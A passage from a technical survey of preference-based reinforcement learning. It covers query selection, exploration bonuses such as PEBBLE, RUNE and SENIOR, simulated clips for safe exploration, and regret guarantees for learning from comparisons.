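| MCMC on the last layer | 0.03 | < 0.001 |
| PreferenceEKF | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| Dropout | −0.02 | 0.825 |

Dropout fits the explanation because its uncertainty estimates are often poor, and using them to select queries was no better than choosing queries at random. The ensemble fits less well, since its variance comes from only five networks and is also noisy, yet it gained the most from query selection. It had more room to improve than PreferenceEKF and last-layer MCMC, but less than the Laplace approximation and dropout. On the same measure, PreferenceEKF with random queries was about 0.04 better than the ensemble with selected queries, so the choice of learner mattered more here than query selection.

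The choice of score also mattered. When queries were chosen by information gain, none of the five methods did worse than with random queries. With each of the other two scores, disagreement and entropy, at least one method did worse.

These experiments measured how well a reward model predicts answers about a fixed collection of clips. The 2017 and PEBBLE experiments instead measured the behaviour of an agent that changed as it learned. A reward model can improve on average over the recorded clips without improving where the agent needs it.

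### Questions about behaviour the agent has abandoned

PEBBLE trains its agent on stored past experience and draws the clips for its queries from the same store. It may therefore ask about clumsy movements that the agent no longer makes. *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Li et al., 2023) argues that this wastes many of the answers.

In the simplest example, a point has to cross a square to reach the opposite corner, and the teacher answers only eight queries, each about two five-step clips. Random selection and disagreement-based selection both tended to pick clips from places the current policy rarely visited. The agent learned much faster when the queries used recent clips instead. Similarly, on three walking and running tasks, the current policy assigned a low probability to the actions in the clips that PEBBLE selected. Restricting the choice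 to recent clips raised both this probability and the agent's performance.

The new method, QPA, differs only slightly from PEBBLE. In these experiments, PEBBLE chose pairs from the last 100 trajectories. QPA keeps only the last 10 on most tasks, or 30 to 60 for the robot arm, and picks pairs from them at random. It needs one reward model instead of three because it does not measure disagreement between models.

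Hu and colleagues support the idea with a bound on errors in the agent's value estimates, its predictions of future return. Let $\epsilon$ be the average error of the learned reward over the states and actions that the current policy visits, and $\alpha$ the average error from estimating long-term value under that learned reward. The total error is then at most

$$\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma}+\alpha,$$

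where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an average reward error of 0.01 adds at most 1. Errors in places the policy never visits do not enter the formula. However, the bound only concerns how accurately the agent values its current policy. It gives no guarantee that the agent will discover a better one.

The full method also trains the agent more often on recent experience and makes 20 shortened copies of each labelled pair, so the results below reflect three changes at once. They are average returns over five runs, except for the door task, where they are success rates.

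| Task | Queries | True reward | PEBBLE | QPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker, walking | 100 | 949 | 389 | 803 |
| Cheetah, running | 100 | 812 | 521 | 653 |
| Four-legged walker, running | 1,000 | 660 | 410 | 496 |
| Humanoid, standing | 10,000 | 503 | 385 | 467 |
| Unlocking a door | 2,000 | 100% | 74% | 80% |

The gain on the first task is large, but the gain on the door task means little because the standard deviation was about 38 percentage points for both methods. Choosing recent clips helped by itself, but combining this with training on recent experience worked better. The researchers also tried drawing 20% or 50% of the queries from the agent's entire history, in case it contained useful behaviour that the policy had dropped, but this made the results worse.

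A scripted teacher that never erred gave all of these answers. The code came from *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark that can also simulate teachers who make various kinds of mistakes, so a harder test with imperfect teachers was possible.

Old clips probably do not explain the 2017 failures either. Hu and colleagues point out that the problem does not arise when an agent learns only from fresh experience, as the 2017 agents did.

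### Answers that would not change the decision

Even a question about a recent clip can be irrelevant to the decision at hand. Suppose a robot has to choose between a fast route and a smooth one, and the two are equally noisy. It is uncertain which route the person prefers and whether they mind noise, so there are four candidate rewards, and the program assigns them equal probability.

One query compares a loud clip with a quiet one. Half the candidates give the loud clip a 95% chance of being preferred and half give it 5%, so the information gain is 0.71 bits. Another query compares a slightly faster clip with a slightly smoother one. Half the candidates give the faster clip a 70% chance and half give it 30%, so the information gain is 0.12 bits. Maximizing information gain therefore selects the query about loudness, even though its answer cannot help the robot choose a route.

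The remedy is to measure information about the best behaviour $b$ instead of the reward weights:

$$h(\bar p)-\sum_b P(b)\,h(\bar p_b).$$

Here $\bar p_b$ is the average probability of the answer among the rewards under which $b$ is best. For the noise question, this average is 0.5 whichever route is best, so the score is 1 − 1 = 0. The question about routes still scores 0.12 bits, so it ranks first.

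*Information Directed Reward Learning* applies this idea to reinforcement learning by scoring each query by how much it reveals about the difference in return between plausibly optimal policies. *A Generalized Acquisition Function* treats two rewards as equivalent if, for example, they rank behaviours in the same order, and does not select queries to tell them apart.

Medicine is an unusually good setting for testing query selection because the decision is explicit. In *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes*, Giordani, Even and colleagues (2026) consider two drug treatments for Parkinson's disease, levodopa and dopamine agonists. Each affects 13 outcomes, such as tremor, sleep and hallucinations. A clinician compares pairs of outcome profiles, and a Gaussian process learns how the clinician weighs the outcomes. The treatment decision for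 each kind of patient depends only on the probability that the outcome under agonists would be preferred to the outcome under levodopa. If that probability exceeds one half, the patient should get agonists.

Their score is the expected information a query gives about this number, averaged over the patients to be treated. Computing it exactly would be slow, so they approximate the number by a linear function of the Gaussian process. The approximated number and the difference in value between the two profiles are then jointly Gaussian. If the two are uncorrelated, the query scores zero, however uncertain its answer is.

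The researchers compared this score with three alternatives, using the same Gaussian process and starting from the same 20 random comparisons. The first is random choice. The second, BALD, measures information gain about the whole preference model. The third, EPIG, measures information gain about the clinician's answers on individual pairs of outcomes, with one outcome in each pair under agonists and the other under levodopa. The table gives the squared error in the treatment effect, multiplied by 1,000 and averaged over 15 runs.

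| Queries chosen by | Mild effect, 40 comparisons | Mild effect, 80 | Mild effect, 150 | Tiny effect, 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 12.4 | 10.6 | 4.7 | 2.9 |
| Information about the whole model (BALD) | 13.2 | 8.7 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Information about single answers (EPIG) | 11.7 | 5.3 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Information about the treatment effect | 6.3 | 2.4 | 0.3 | 1.3 |

In a scenario where agonists reduced tremor but harmed cognition, more so in older patients, the right treatment depended on a few specific trade-offs. With a mild effect and 40 comparisons, ordinary information gain was no better than random choice, while the targeted score halved the error. When the two drugs had almost identical effects, the targeted score had no advantage over the other two information scores.

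The patients came from a partly simulated cohort, and the clinician was a program with a known formula. Real clinicians disagree with one another, but Giordani and colleagues model only an average clinician.

### When the person attends to something else

A well-chosen query can still produce a misleading answer if the person judges the clips by different criteria than the program assumes. Suppose a robot carries a mug past a laptop and a person. Clip A stays 2 units further from the laptop, and clip B stays 1 unit further from the person. Someone who gives both distances a weight of 1 picks A 73% of the time if they attend to both, but 27% of the time if they look only at the distance to the person. In the second case, a program that assumes full attention would infer that they hardly care about the laptop.

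Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, add attention to the Bradley-Terry model. Each feature $l$ of a clip gets a factor $\beta_l$ as well as a weight $w_l$:

$$P(A)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\sum_l \beta_l w_l(\phi_l(A)-\phi_l(B))}},$$

where $\phi_l(A)$ is the total of the feature over clip A. A factor of zero means that the person ignored the feature. The program does not try to infer these factors from the answers, which Xing's proof gives reason to distrust. It tells the person which features to look at, then sets the factors for all other features to zero.

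It decides what to ask about from the person's earlier demonstrations. An existing method sorts the features into those the person demonstrated well, those they neglected, and those irrelevant to the task. The program fits a bell curve to the reward weights implied by the demonstrations, then edits it:

- For well-demonstrated features, it keeps the mean and spread.
- For neglected features, it makes the prior flat, because the demonstrations may have suggested a wrong weight.
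- For irrelevant features, it holds the weights near zero, more tightly the more confident a language model is that they are irrelevant.

Most of the remaining uncertainty now concerns the neglected features, so ordinary information gain selects questions about them.

Merker and colleagues simulated a robot arm carrying a utensil or a cup of coffee, with ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of four relevant features. With the edited prior, the reward was 13.0% higher after five queries and 11.3% higher after ten than with standard information gain starting from the unedited demonstrations, averaged over 20 set-ups. Learning was also faster than when the score targeted the neglected features but the prior was left unchanged. The faulty prior was therefore a large part of the problem, and a better score alone could not fix it.

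In a study with 12 people, the edited prior and the instructions about attention each significantly improved the learned reward after ten queries (p < 0.001), and using both helped more than the sum of their separate effects. Participants found the questions easier to answer when they knew what to look at, but they did not clearly prefer having instructions, and some wanted to balance the features themselves. The program received the correct list of neglected features, which a real robot would have to work out. In the simulations, mistakes in this list gave the program a worse starting reward.

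The instructions can also do harm if they continue too long. With one neglected feature, the simulated reward improved at first and then declined. The program limits the overall size of the weights, so the other weights had to shrink as the weight on the neglected feature grew. The person was attending to only one feature, so no answer could correct the balance. Widening the person's attention as learning proceeds might solve this, but the researchers have not tested it.

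### Selection distorts the training data

That decline is one case of a more general problem, which is that selected queries are not a fair sample of the situations in which the agent will use the reward. Bayes' rule needs no correction for this, because the probability of an answer, given the question and the reward function, does not depend on why the program asked. But that is enough only if one of the allowed reward functions describes the person correctly. Otherwise, the best-fitting function depends on which questions the program asked.

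Suppose a person wants a delivery robot to speed up until it reaches 5 km/h and to slow down above that. The reward model has a single weight for speed, so it must favour either faster driving at every speed or slower driving at every speed. Nine-tenths of the robot's driving is below 5 km/h. If random queries compare clips with similar differences in speed, most answers favour the faster clip and the learned weight is positive. If the candidate rewards disagree mainly about high speeds, query selection might draw seven in ten queries from above 5 km/h. The learned weight then becomes negative, which is wrong for nine-tenths of the driving.

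Holding back some of the selected answers as a test would not reveal the error, since they have the same bias. A separate random sample would reveal it, but would require extra labels. Statisticians often correct for uneven sampling by giving more weight to items that were unlikely to be chosen. This doesn't work if the program always takes the pair with the highest score, because the other pairs had no chance of being chosen.

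Targeted scores can make the distortion worse for people outside the target group, and Giordani and colleagues warn that their learned preferences may be less accurate for groups that are rare among the patients to be treated. Labels can also cluster when no selection rule is used. Christiano and colleagues suggest that their contractors' uneven pace concentrated labels in narrow parts of the Atari games, which may help explain why human answers often worked slightly less well than scripted ones.

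### When random choice is good enough

How well random queries work depends on the pool they are drawn from. QPA's random pairs did well because nearly every recent clip showed something the agent was currently doing. Random queries also work well when the learner learns a lot from any answer, as PreferenceEKF did. Strong pretraining may have a similar effect in language models, where *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) notes that simple baselines can be surprisingly competitive.

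Random selection also takes less computation. In Zhou and Biyik's experiments, choosing 60 queries by information gain added about three and a half hours to a run with last-layer MCMC, but only about two minutes with PreferenceEKF. Hours of extra computing make sense only when each answer takes a lot of time or money to get.

Random selection does badly when few of the possible queries matter. In the Parkinson's experiments with a strong treatment effect, random selection had an error of 11.3 after 150 comparisons, while selection using the targeted score had an error of 1.3 after 80.

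## How does a control agent find behaviour worth asking about?

Suppose a robot arm should learn to open a drawer but has only waved in the air so far, so the drawer is shut in every recorded clip. If two candidate reward functions differ only in whether they favour an open or a closed drawer, they predict the same answer to every available question. The information gain is zero for every pair of clips, and no acquisition function can help until the arm moves the drawer.

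People also find clips of an agent acting at random hard to judge because, as Lee and colleagues point out, such an agent reaches few states and does not move coherently. Experiments with a scripted teacher hide part of this problem, because a program can rank two useless clips when the gripper is a centimetre closer to the handle in one of them. A person would probably see no difference.

The agent doesn't know how the environment responds, for example that pulling the handle moves the drawer, or what the person wants, for example whether the drawer should end up open. It can learn about the environment by trying things out, which takes no human time but may be slow or dangerous. To learn what the person wants, it needs their answers. Most exploration methods give the agent an *intrinsic reward*, a bonus that the program computes without human labels. They differ in whether the bonus favours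 learning about the environment or about what the person wants.

### Practice before the first question

PEBBLE begins with a period of practice in which the agent receives no reward from the person or the task. It earns only a bonus for visiting a wide range of states. The formal target is the entropy of the states it visits,

$$H(s) = -\mathbb{E}[\log p(s)],$$

where $p(s)$ is how often the agent is in state $s$. If an agent divides its time equally among ten places, the entropy is 2.3 (using natural logarithms). If it spends 91% of its time in one place and 1% in each of the others, the entropy is 0.5.

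A robot's states are lists of continuous measurements, so the program cannot count visits to separate places. PEBBLE instead measures how far each state is from similar states the agent has already visited:

$$r^{\text{int}}(s_t) = \log \lVert s_t - s_t^{k}\rVert.$$

Here $s_t^k$ is the $k$-th nearest neighbour of $s_t$ among all stored states. Suppose a robot has visited positions 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 on a line, and $k$ is 1. Position 0.15 is 0.05 from its nearest neighbour, so its bonus is −3.0, while position 1.3 is 1 away and its bonus is 0. The robot therefore learns to go to 1.3. As stored states accumulate there, the bonus falls and the robot moves on to other places.

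After 10,000 steps of practice, the usual loop of questions and training begins. PEBBLE trains the agent with *soft actor-critic* (SAC), an *off-policy* algorithm, so it can reuse stored experience. The 2017 system used *on-policy* algorithms, which learn only from fresh experience. They work better with a reward model that keeps changing, but they need far more experience.

The rewards stored with old experience become outdated when the reward model changes. Suppose an early reward model gave a step a reward of 0.8, but after more answers the model would give it −0.3. An agent that learned from the stored 0.8 would still be trying to maximise the old reward. PEBBLE therefore recomputes the reward of every stored step each time the reward model changes. This takes some computation but no new movement or answers. It also makes the aimless practice useful as training data, because those steps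 now have rewards too.

Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE with a scripted teacher on a running cheetah and on two-legged and four-legged walkers. With 1,400 answers per task, PEBBLE did as well as SAC trained on the true reward. They also rebuilt the 2017 method with PPO, a newer on-policy algorithm. Even with at least as many answers as PEBBLE, this version did not match PPO trained on the true reward. On six robot-arm tasks from Meta-World, PEBBLE again matched SAC trained on the true reward.

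These comparisons change several things at once, so the researchers also added the parts one by one on the four-legged walker, with 1,400 answers and ten runs. Recomputing old rewards improved performance greatly. Adding the practice period made learning faster and raised the final performance further. Practice also helped the rebuilt 2017 method on both walkers, though the paper reports no such gain for the cheetah. That method cannot reuse stored experience, so the benefit must have come from better questions or from starting with a policy that could already move, but the experiments do not separate the two.

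The researchers then answered questions themselves. With 50 answers, they taught the one-legged hopper to do a backflip, which had taken about 900 in 2017. With 200, they taught the four-legged robot to wave a front leg. An agent trained on the benchmark's own reward had earned the maximum score while walking on one leg, and 200 answers were enough to teach walking on both. The researchers had designed the algorithm and knew what it needed, so other people might need to give more answers.

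Later systems use this kind of practice too. *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (2025) includes it because nothing else can guide the policy before a reward model exists. *LEMUR* (2026), which learns a separate reward model for each of several objectives, uses the same nearest-neighbour bonus to avoid uninformative first questions.

The bonus only encourages the agent to explore the environment. It treats all unfamiliar states alike, even though a robot arm can reach thousands of new poses without touching anything. *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery* (2025) argues that related methods, which train an agent in many distinct skills without a reward, ignore the context in which the agent acts. It proposes training for varied skills and human preferences together.

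### A bonus for uncertainty about the reward

After the practice period, PEBBLE's agent simply pursues the predicted reward, apart from the randomness built into SAC. Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, add a bonus for steps on which the reward models disagree. Their method, RUNE, explores what the person wants. It trains an ensemble of three reward models and gives the agent

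$$r_t = \hat r_{\text{mean}} + \beta_t\, \hat r_{\text{std}}, \qquad \beta_t = \beta_0(1-\rho)^t,$$

where $\hat r_{\text{mean}}$ and $\hat r_{\text{std}}$ are the mean and standard deviation of the three predictions.

Suppose the three models predict rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 for an action. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.245. At the start of training, RUNE adds 0.05 times the standard deviation to the mean, which gives a total of 0.512. If all three models predict 0.505 for another action, its total is 0.505. The agent tries the uncertain action first, although its predicted reward is slightly lower. Once the weight has decayed from 0.05 to 0.01, the uncertain action's total is 0.502, and the agent prefers the other one. The weight halves every 700 to 69,000 training steps, depending on the decay rate.

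The bonus is small, at most 0.05, because every prediction lies between −1 and 1. But it adds up over an episode and draws the agent to places where the person's answers have not yet determined the reward. Clips from those places can then become queries. After each round of answers, RUNE recomputes the bonus and the reward for every stored step.

Liang and colleagues added RUNE to PEBBLE, keeping PEBBLE's practice period, and tested the combination on six Meta-World tasks. A scripted teacher answered the queries without errors. The table lists final success rates in per cent, with standard deviations over five runs, for the smaller of the two query budgets they tried on each task.

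| Task | Queries | PEBBLE | PEBBLE with RUNE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 5,000 | 94 ± 8 | 99 ± 2 |
| Sweep an object into a hole | 5,000 | 80 ± 8 | 90 ± 14 |
| Unlock a door | 2,500 | 64 ± 45 | 80 ± 40 |
| Open a door | 2,000 | 90 ± 20 | 100 ± 0 |
| Close a door | 500 | 80 ± 40 | 100 ± 0 |
| Close a window | 500 | 86 ± 28 | 99 ± 2 |

With these budgets, RUNE did at least as well on every task as PEBBLE did with twice as many queries. The differences on individual tasks are fragile, though. Four perfect runs and one complete failure would give an average of 80% with a standard deviation of 40 points, so the gain in closing a door may depend on a single run. With 10,000 queries, RUNE also raised an on-policy method's success rate at pressing a button from 35% to 51%.

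The researchers compared RUNE with three bonuses for exploring the environment, based on state entropy, the error in predicting the next state, and disagreement among five models that predict the next state. All three made PEBBLE learn faster, but RUNE helped more. On the door-opening task, RUNE's reward model also came closer to the true reward than PEBBLE's. Using five or seven reward models instead of three made little difference, which is reassuring because a standard deviation estimated from three predictions is very noisy.

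### Clips of behaviour that never happened

An agent that explores in the real world has to perform every behaviour it wants to ask about. Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) observe in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* that such an agent must drive a car off a cliff to learn not to. The alternative is to train a *dynamics model*, which predicts the next state from the current state and action. A program can chain these predictions to produce clips of behaviour the agent has never tried.

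Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, call their version of this idea ReQueST. For each question, the program searches for the simulated trajectory $\tau$ that maximises

$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau),$$

where $p(\tau)$ is the trajectory's probability under the model and $\lambda$ sets how realistic the clip has to be. The program uses four versions of the score $J$ in turn:

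- high disagreement among the reward models, to find out what the person wants;
- high predicted reward, to reveal behaviour that the reward model wrongly rates as good;
- low predicted reward, to collect examples of dangerous behaviour;
- a large distance from all clips labelled so far.

In ReQueST, the person labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral rather than comparing clips. The paper notes that comparisons could be used instead.

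In one test, a point had to reach a goal in one corner of a square and avoid a trap near the opposite corner. During training it started far from the trap and rarely met it, but in the final test it started near the trap. ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe state from simulated clips, and its agent never entered the trap. Agents that had asked only about their real behaviour failed 75% of the time. The researchers designed this test so that ordinary training would rarely reach the trap, and they used a program to supply the labels.

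How realistic the clips should be depended on the task. In the square, the search had to be free to place the point anywhere, even in places it could not reach under the dynamics model. In a car-racing game, the method worked best when every clip strictly followed the dynamics model. Unrealistic clips let the agent ask about rare situations, but people may not be able to interpret them.

Rahtz and colleagues tested ReQueST in a simulated 3D arena, where an agent had to collect three apples and could fall off the edge. Twenty contractors first spent a total of 160 hours exploring the arena, while trying to avoid the edge, to provide data for the dynamics model. One contractor then spent ten hours drawing curves to rate each moment of 700 simulated clips. The agent collected two of the three apples on average. Training involved 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events than standard reinforcement learning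 with the true reward, and the contractors' own mistakes were the main obstacle to reducing them further. The method still required human effort, mostly for exploration.

*Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (Liu, Datta and colleagues, 2023) uses simulated clips for ordinary comparisons. To plan its actions, the agent draws many random action sequences, simulates each one and scores it with the current reward model. It keeps the best sequences, draws new ones similar to them, and repeats this several times. The agent carries out only the first action of the final plan and then plans again, a procedure called *model predictive control*.

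This planning produces clips as a by-product. Early rounds contain a wide variety of behaviour, while the last round contains the behaviour that currently scores highest under the reward model. The program saves trajectories from every round and uses information gain to pick pairs to compare, so a person can reject a bad plan before the robot carries it out. The method also explores the environment by adding a novelty bonus to each plan's score.

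The table compares how many real trajectories the method and PEBBLE used before and during reward learning. Both received the same number of answers from a program that made no mistakes.

| Task | Method | Before | During | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, from coordinates | PEBBLE | 150 | 200 | 100% success |
| | Liu and colleagues | 1,000 | 30 | 100% success |
| Maze, from images | PEBBLE | 5,000 | 3,300 | 0% success |
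| | Liu and colleagues | 2,000 | 800 | 25% success |
| Scratching an itch | PEBBLE | 150 | 100 | reward −46.1 |
| | Liu and colleagues | 2,500 | 8 | reward −26.9 |

The paper emphasises how little real experience the method needs during reward learning. But if we include the data for the dynamics model, the method used about three times as much experience as PEBBLE in the simple maze and ten times as much for the itch. The exception is the image maze, where it used less experience than PEBBLE and still did better.

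A dynamics model doesn't depend on anyone's preferences, so the same model can serve many people, which can make up for the experience needed to train it. In the simple maze, if PEBBLE's practice could also be shared, the two methods would need equal experience for five users, and the dynamics model would save experience from the sixth. The safety benefit depends on gathering the training data safely. Liu and colleagues used random or novelty-seeking actions, which could be dangerous on a real robot. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in ReQueST and suggest careful human demonstrations instead, which Rahtz and colleagues used.

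### Novel but irrelevant

An uncertainty bonus rewards the agent for going where the reward models disagree, whether or not the place matters for the task. In *SENIOR*, Ni, Lu and colleagues (2025) mapped where a simulated arm went while learning to lock a door. By 200,000 steps, the arm trained with their method was concentrating on the area around the lock. The arm trained with RUNE did not clearly favour that area, apparently because the reward was more uncertain elsewhere.

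SENIOR's bonus depends on the ratio

$$g(p) = \frac{f_{\text{preference}}(p)}{f_{\text{visited}}(p)},$$

which compares how common a gripper position $p$ is in the preference data with how common it is in the agent's experience. If positions near the lock make up 20% of the preference data but only 2% of the visits, the ratio is 10. A far corner with 1% of each has a ratio of 1. The program scales the ratio to lie between 0 and 1 and adds it to the learned reward with a decaying weight. This rewards unfamiliar places only if they resemble what people have been asked about. It cannot point to a place that no labelled clip has shown, and SENIOR still starts with PEBBLE's practice period.

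Across six simulated robot-arm tasks, adding SENIOR to PEBBLE raised the average success rate from 53% to 86%. Part of the gain came from a new rule for choosing queries, which favours clips with a lot of movement in different directions. The researchers also took the best of several training runs for each method and transferred the policy to a real arm, with all exploration done in simulation. SENIOR combined with MRN, another preference-learning method, opened a door in 85% of trials and closed a box in 60%, against 55% and 30% for MRN alone.

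Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *UBP2*, give separate bonuses for the agent's two unknowns. Their agent plans with a dynamics model that it learns during training, so it needs no separate data collection beforehand. It scores a plan of $H$ steps by

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t\left(\mu^r_t+\lambda_r\sigma^r_t+\lambda_d\sigma^d_t\right)+\gamma^H\left(\mu^q_H+\lambda_q\sigma^q_H\right).$$

Here $\mu^r$ is the predicted reward, and $\mu^q$ is the estimated value of everything after the plan ends. The three $\sigma$ terms are the uncertainties about the reward ($r$), the environment's response ($d$) and the long-term value ($q$). The program adjusts their weights $\lambda$ during training and chooses queries that combine high predicted reward with high uncertainty. Once the answers run out, the agent stops planning and follows an ordinary learned policy.

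The researchers removed parts of the method in turn on ten Meta-World tasks. The table shows the average success rate over all of training, which reflects both learning speed and final skill.

| Version | Average success |
|---|---|
| Full method | 76.1% |
| No bonus for uncertainty about the reward | 75.5% |
| No bonus for uncertainty about long-term value | 74.3% |
| No bonus for uncertainty about the environment | 69.8% |
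| Ordinary choice of queries | 69.3% |
| None of these | 62.6% |

Uncertainty about the environment appears to matter more here than uncertainty about the reward, the kind RUNE relies on. But the bonus for long-term value reflects both kinds, so the agent still explores the reward when the reward bonus is removed. The results are also noisy. A version with neither the reward bonus nor the environment bonus reached 72.5%, more than the version that lacked only the environment bonus. Most of these figures come from five runs per task, and a program answered all the preference queries.

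A language model can give the agent relevant behaviour before it explores. *PRIMT* uses one to generate varied trajectories that fit the task, then adds them to the agent's store before training. The trajectories only need to make the first comparisons meaningful, so they can include failures, such as an arm that reaches for the drawer and misses the handle.

### Novel and dangerous

Suppose a walking robot's three reward models predict −0.9, 0 and 0.9 for a step onto a ledge, because no labelled clip has shown one. The mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 0.73, so RUNE initially adds a bonus of 0.037. If all three models predict 0.03 for staying on the path, the robot steps onto the ledge. Subtracting 0.037 instead would have kept it on the path, and Nabail and colleagues cite an earlier method that subtracts its uncertainty. The sign of the term therefore determines whether the agent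 seeks or avoids behaviour its reward models are uncertain about, and an agent that always avoids such behaviour will never produce the clip needed to resolve the uncertainty.

One way to explore safely is to use simulation. In *PrioriTouch* (2025), a robot whose arms touch a person's body has to learn which contacts matter most to that person. Trying a different order of priorities on the person could suddenly increase the force elsewhere on the body. After a complaint, the robot therefore moves to a safe position and tests other orders in a *digital twin*, a simulated copy of the situation. It resumes contact only after settling on a new order.

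Another option is to have a person watch the agent during training and intervene. *OHP-RL* (2026) trained a real Franka arm on three manipulation tasks this way and treated each intervention as a sign of what the person prefers, which limits both wasted and unsafe exploration. This takes a lot of human attention, which preference learning is supposed to save.

*Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) has a person do the exploring instead. Its method, DROPJ, trains a dynamics model on existing recordings of a driving game. The person then drives inside the model for a few minutes and can leave the road or hit obstacles without harm. DROPJ cuts this session into clips and shows the person randomly chosen pairs to compare. Unlike ReQueST, it doesn't have to search for each question, so the person doesn't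 have to wait while it computes.

DROPJ also asks for the reason behind each choice. If the person prefers clip A for an ordinary reason, such as faster progress, the reward model might be trained towards a 75% chance of A being chosen, which corresponds to A having a return 1.1 points higher than B's. If they reject clip B as unsafe, the target is 100%, and training keeps widening the gap. In tests with real users, having a person explore took far less computing time than other ways of generating clips, and the safety reasons made the final agent safer in the respects people had named, though sometimes its performance or other kinds of safety got worse.

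## What can be proved about exploring with preference feedback?

The evidence for exploration bonuses such as RUNE's comes from experiments. For simpler problems, researchers have proved limits on how much an exploring agent can lose before it learns what the person wants. They have also constructed cases where plausible exploration methods fail.

### Regret, sample complexity and coverage

*Regret* is the return an agent loses by not following the best policy from the start. Each round compares two policies, and both contribute to regret. If the best policy earns 10 and the agent compares policies that earn 6 and 8, the average loss in that round is 3. Under most of the guarantees below, total regret after $T$ rounds grows in proportion to $\sqrt T$. The average loss per round therefore shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$, so halving it takes four times as many comparisons. *Simple regret*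 is the loss from the final policy alone. *Sample complexity* is the number of comparisons an agent needs to come within a given distance of the best return.

*Coverage* describes how well the data represent what a good policy would do. Suppose the language model that supplies the data has two possible responses to a prompt and gives the better one one time in a million. A policy that always gives the better response would use it a million times as often. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) uses *coverability*, which is the same ratio under the best possible way of collecting data. In this example, collecting both responses equally often would reduce the ratio to 2. A large gap between the two ratios means that exploration could help a lot.

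The theorems usually assume that answers follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the true reward belongs to a known class, such as a finite list of reward functions or all weighted sums of $d$ known features.

### Optimism and posterior sampling

An *optimistic* agent considers every reward function that fits the answers reasonably well. It picks the reward function and policy that together give the highest predicted reward, then follows that policy. The agent does well if that reward function is right, and otherwise gets new answers that help rule it out.

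*Posterior sampling* draws one reward function at random from the posterior and follows the best policy for it. In the earlier example of speed and smoothness, an optimistic agent chooses the fast behaviour because it could earn 3, while the balanced behaviour could earn only 1.5. A posterior-sampling agent draws the smoothness reward 15% of the time and then tries the balanced behaviour.

*Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Novoseller, Wei and colleagues, 2019) gave the first regret guarantee for preference-based reinforcement learning. Its agent acts in an environment with finitely many states and actions, and keeps one posterior over rewards and another over how the environment responds. In each round, the agent draws a reward function and an environment model from these posteriors and computes the best policy for that pair, then repeats this with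 fresh draws to get a second policy. It runs each policy once, and a person compares the results. The two policies tend to differ while the posteriors are wide, and both converge to the best policy as the posteriors narrow.

The regret grows as $S\sqrt{2AT\log A}$, where $T$ counts the agent's actions. This holds only in the limit, because the proof relies on the agent's model of the environment becoming accurate and does not bound how long that takes. The proof also replaces the Bradley-Terry curve with a straight line, so that each extra point of return raises the chance of being preferred by the same amount. The method still worked well in simulations with Bradley-Terry answers. One six-state task had a small reward that was easy to find and a large one that was hard to reach. The method usually did better on this task when the answers contained a little noise, because nearly errorless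 answers made it harder to abandon the small reward.

*Dueling RL* (Pacchiano, Saha and Lee, 2021) uses the Bradley-Terry curve and gives a bound for any number of rounds. The reward can depend on the whole trajectory, as long as it is a weighted sum of $d$ known features. The algorithm estimates the weights and keeps every policy that could still be the best, given the possible error in the estimate. It then compares the two remaining policies whose expected features differ most in directions that past comparisons have measured poorly.

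If the agent knows how the environment responds, the main term in the regret is about $\kappa d\sqrt T$. Otherwise the regret has further terms that grow with the numbers of states and actions. The abstract omits $\kappa$, which is the reciprocal of the Bradley-Terry curve's smallest slope over the possible differences in return. The reciprocal of the slope is 4 for two equally good clips, but if returns can differ by as much as 10, $\kappa$ is about 22,000. The algorithm also has to search an enormous set of policies, including those that depend on the entire history so far.

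### Starting from an imperfect rater's answers

An agent often starts with comparisons that someone has already made. *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2026) models a rater who knows the right reward weights only approximately, with an error of standard deviation $1/\lambda$ in each weight, and who sometimes picks the clip they like less. A larger factor $\beta$ in the Bradley-Terry formula means fewer of these mistaken picks.

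Their algorithm, Posterior Sampling for Preference Learning (PSPL), turns these $N$ old comparisons into a starting posterior. It then explores for $K$ rounds by drawing two candidates and comparing their best policies, as Novoseller and colleagues do, and returns the best policy for the most probable reward and environment. The bound is on simple regret, which measures only the quality of this returned policy. It shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{S^2AH^3/K}$, where $H$ is the length of an episode, and falls exponentially as $N$ grows.

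The exponential fall cannot hold in general. With 1,000 states, ten actions and ten-step episodes, the formula gives a regret of almost zero after 200 old comparisons by a near-perfect rater and a single round of exploration. But the 400 clips in those comparisons contain only 4,000 actions, too few to try each of the 10,000 combinations of state and action even once. The formula also assigns a lower error rate to raters who know less, probably because of a sign error.

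The experiments support the general idea. On two small control tasks, regret was lower with more old comparisons and with a more competent rater. The experiments approximate exact posterior draws with models fitted to randomly chosen parts of the data. The algorithm needs values for $\lambda$ and $\beta$, which someone has to estimate for a real rater.

### Optimism for language models

A language model that samples its own responses and learns from comparisons of them explores only by chance. Xie and colleagues prove that this can fail when the model gives a good response too low a probability. They study an online version of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which collects new comparisons during training. In their example with two possible responses, the model has a substantial chance of staying clearly worse than the best one for $\tfrac12 e^{1/(8\eta)}$ rounds, where $\eta$ is the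 strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. That is about 260 rounds for $\eta=0.02$ and 134,000 for $\eta=0.01$, both realistic values for InstructGPT.

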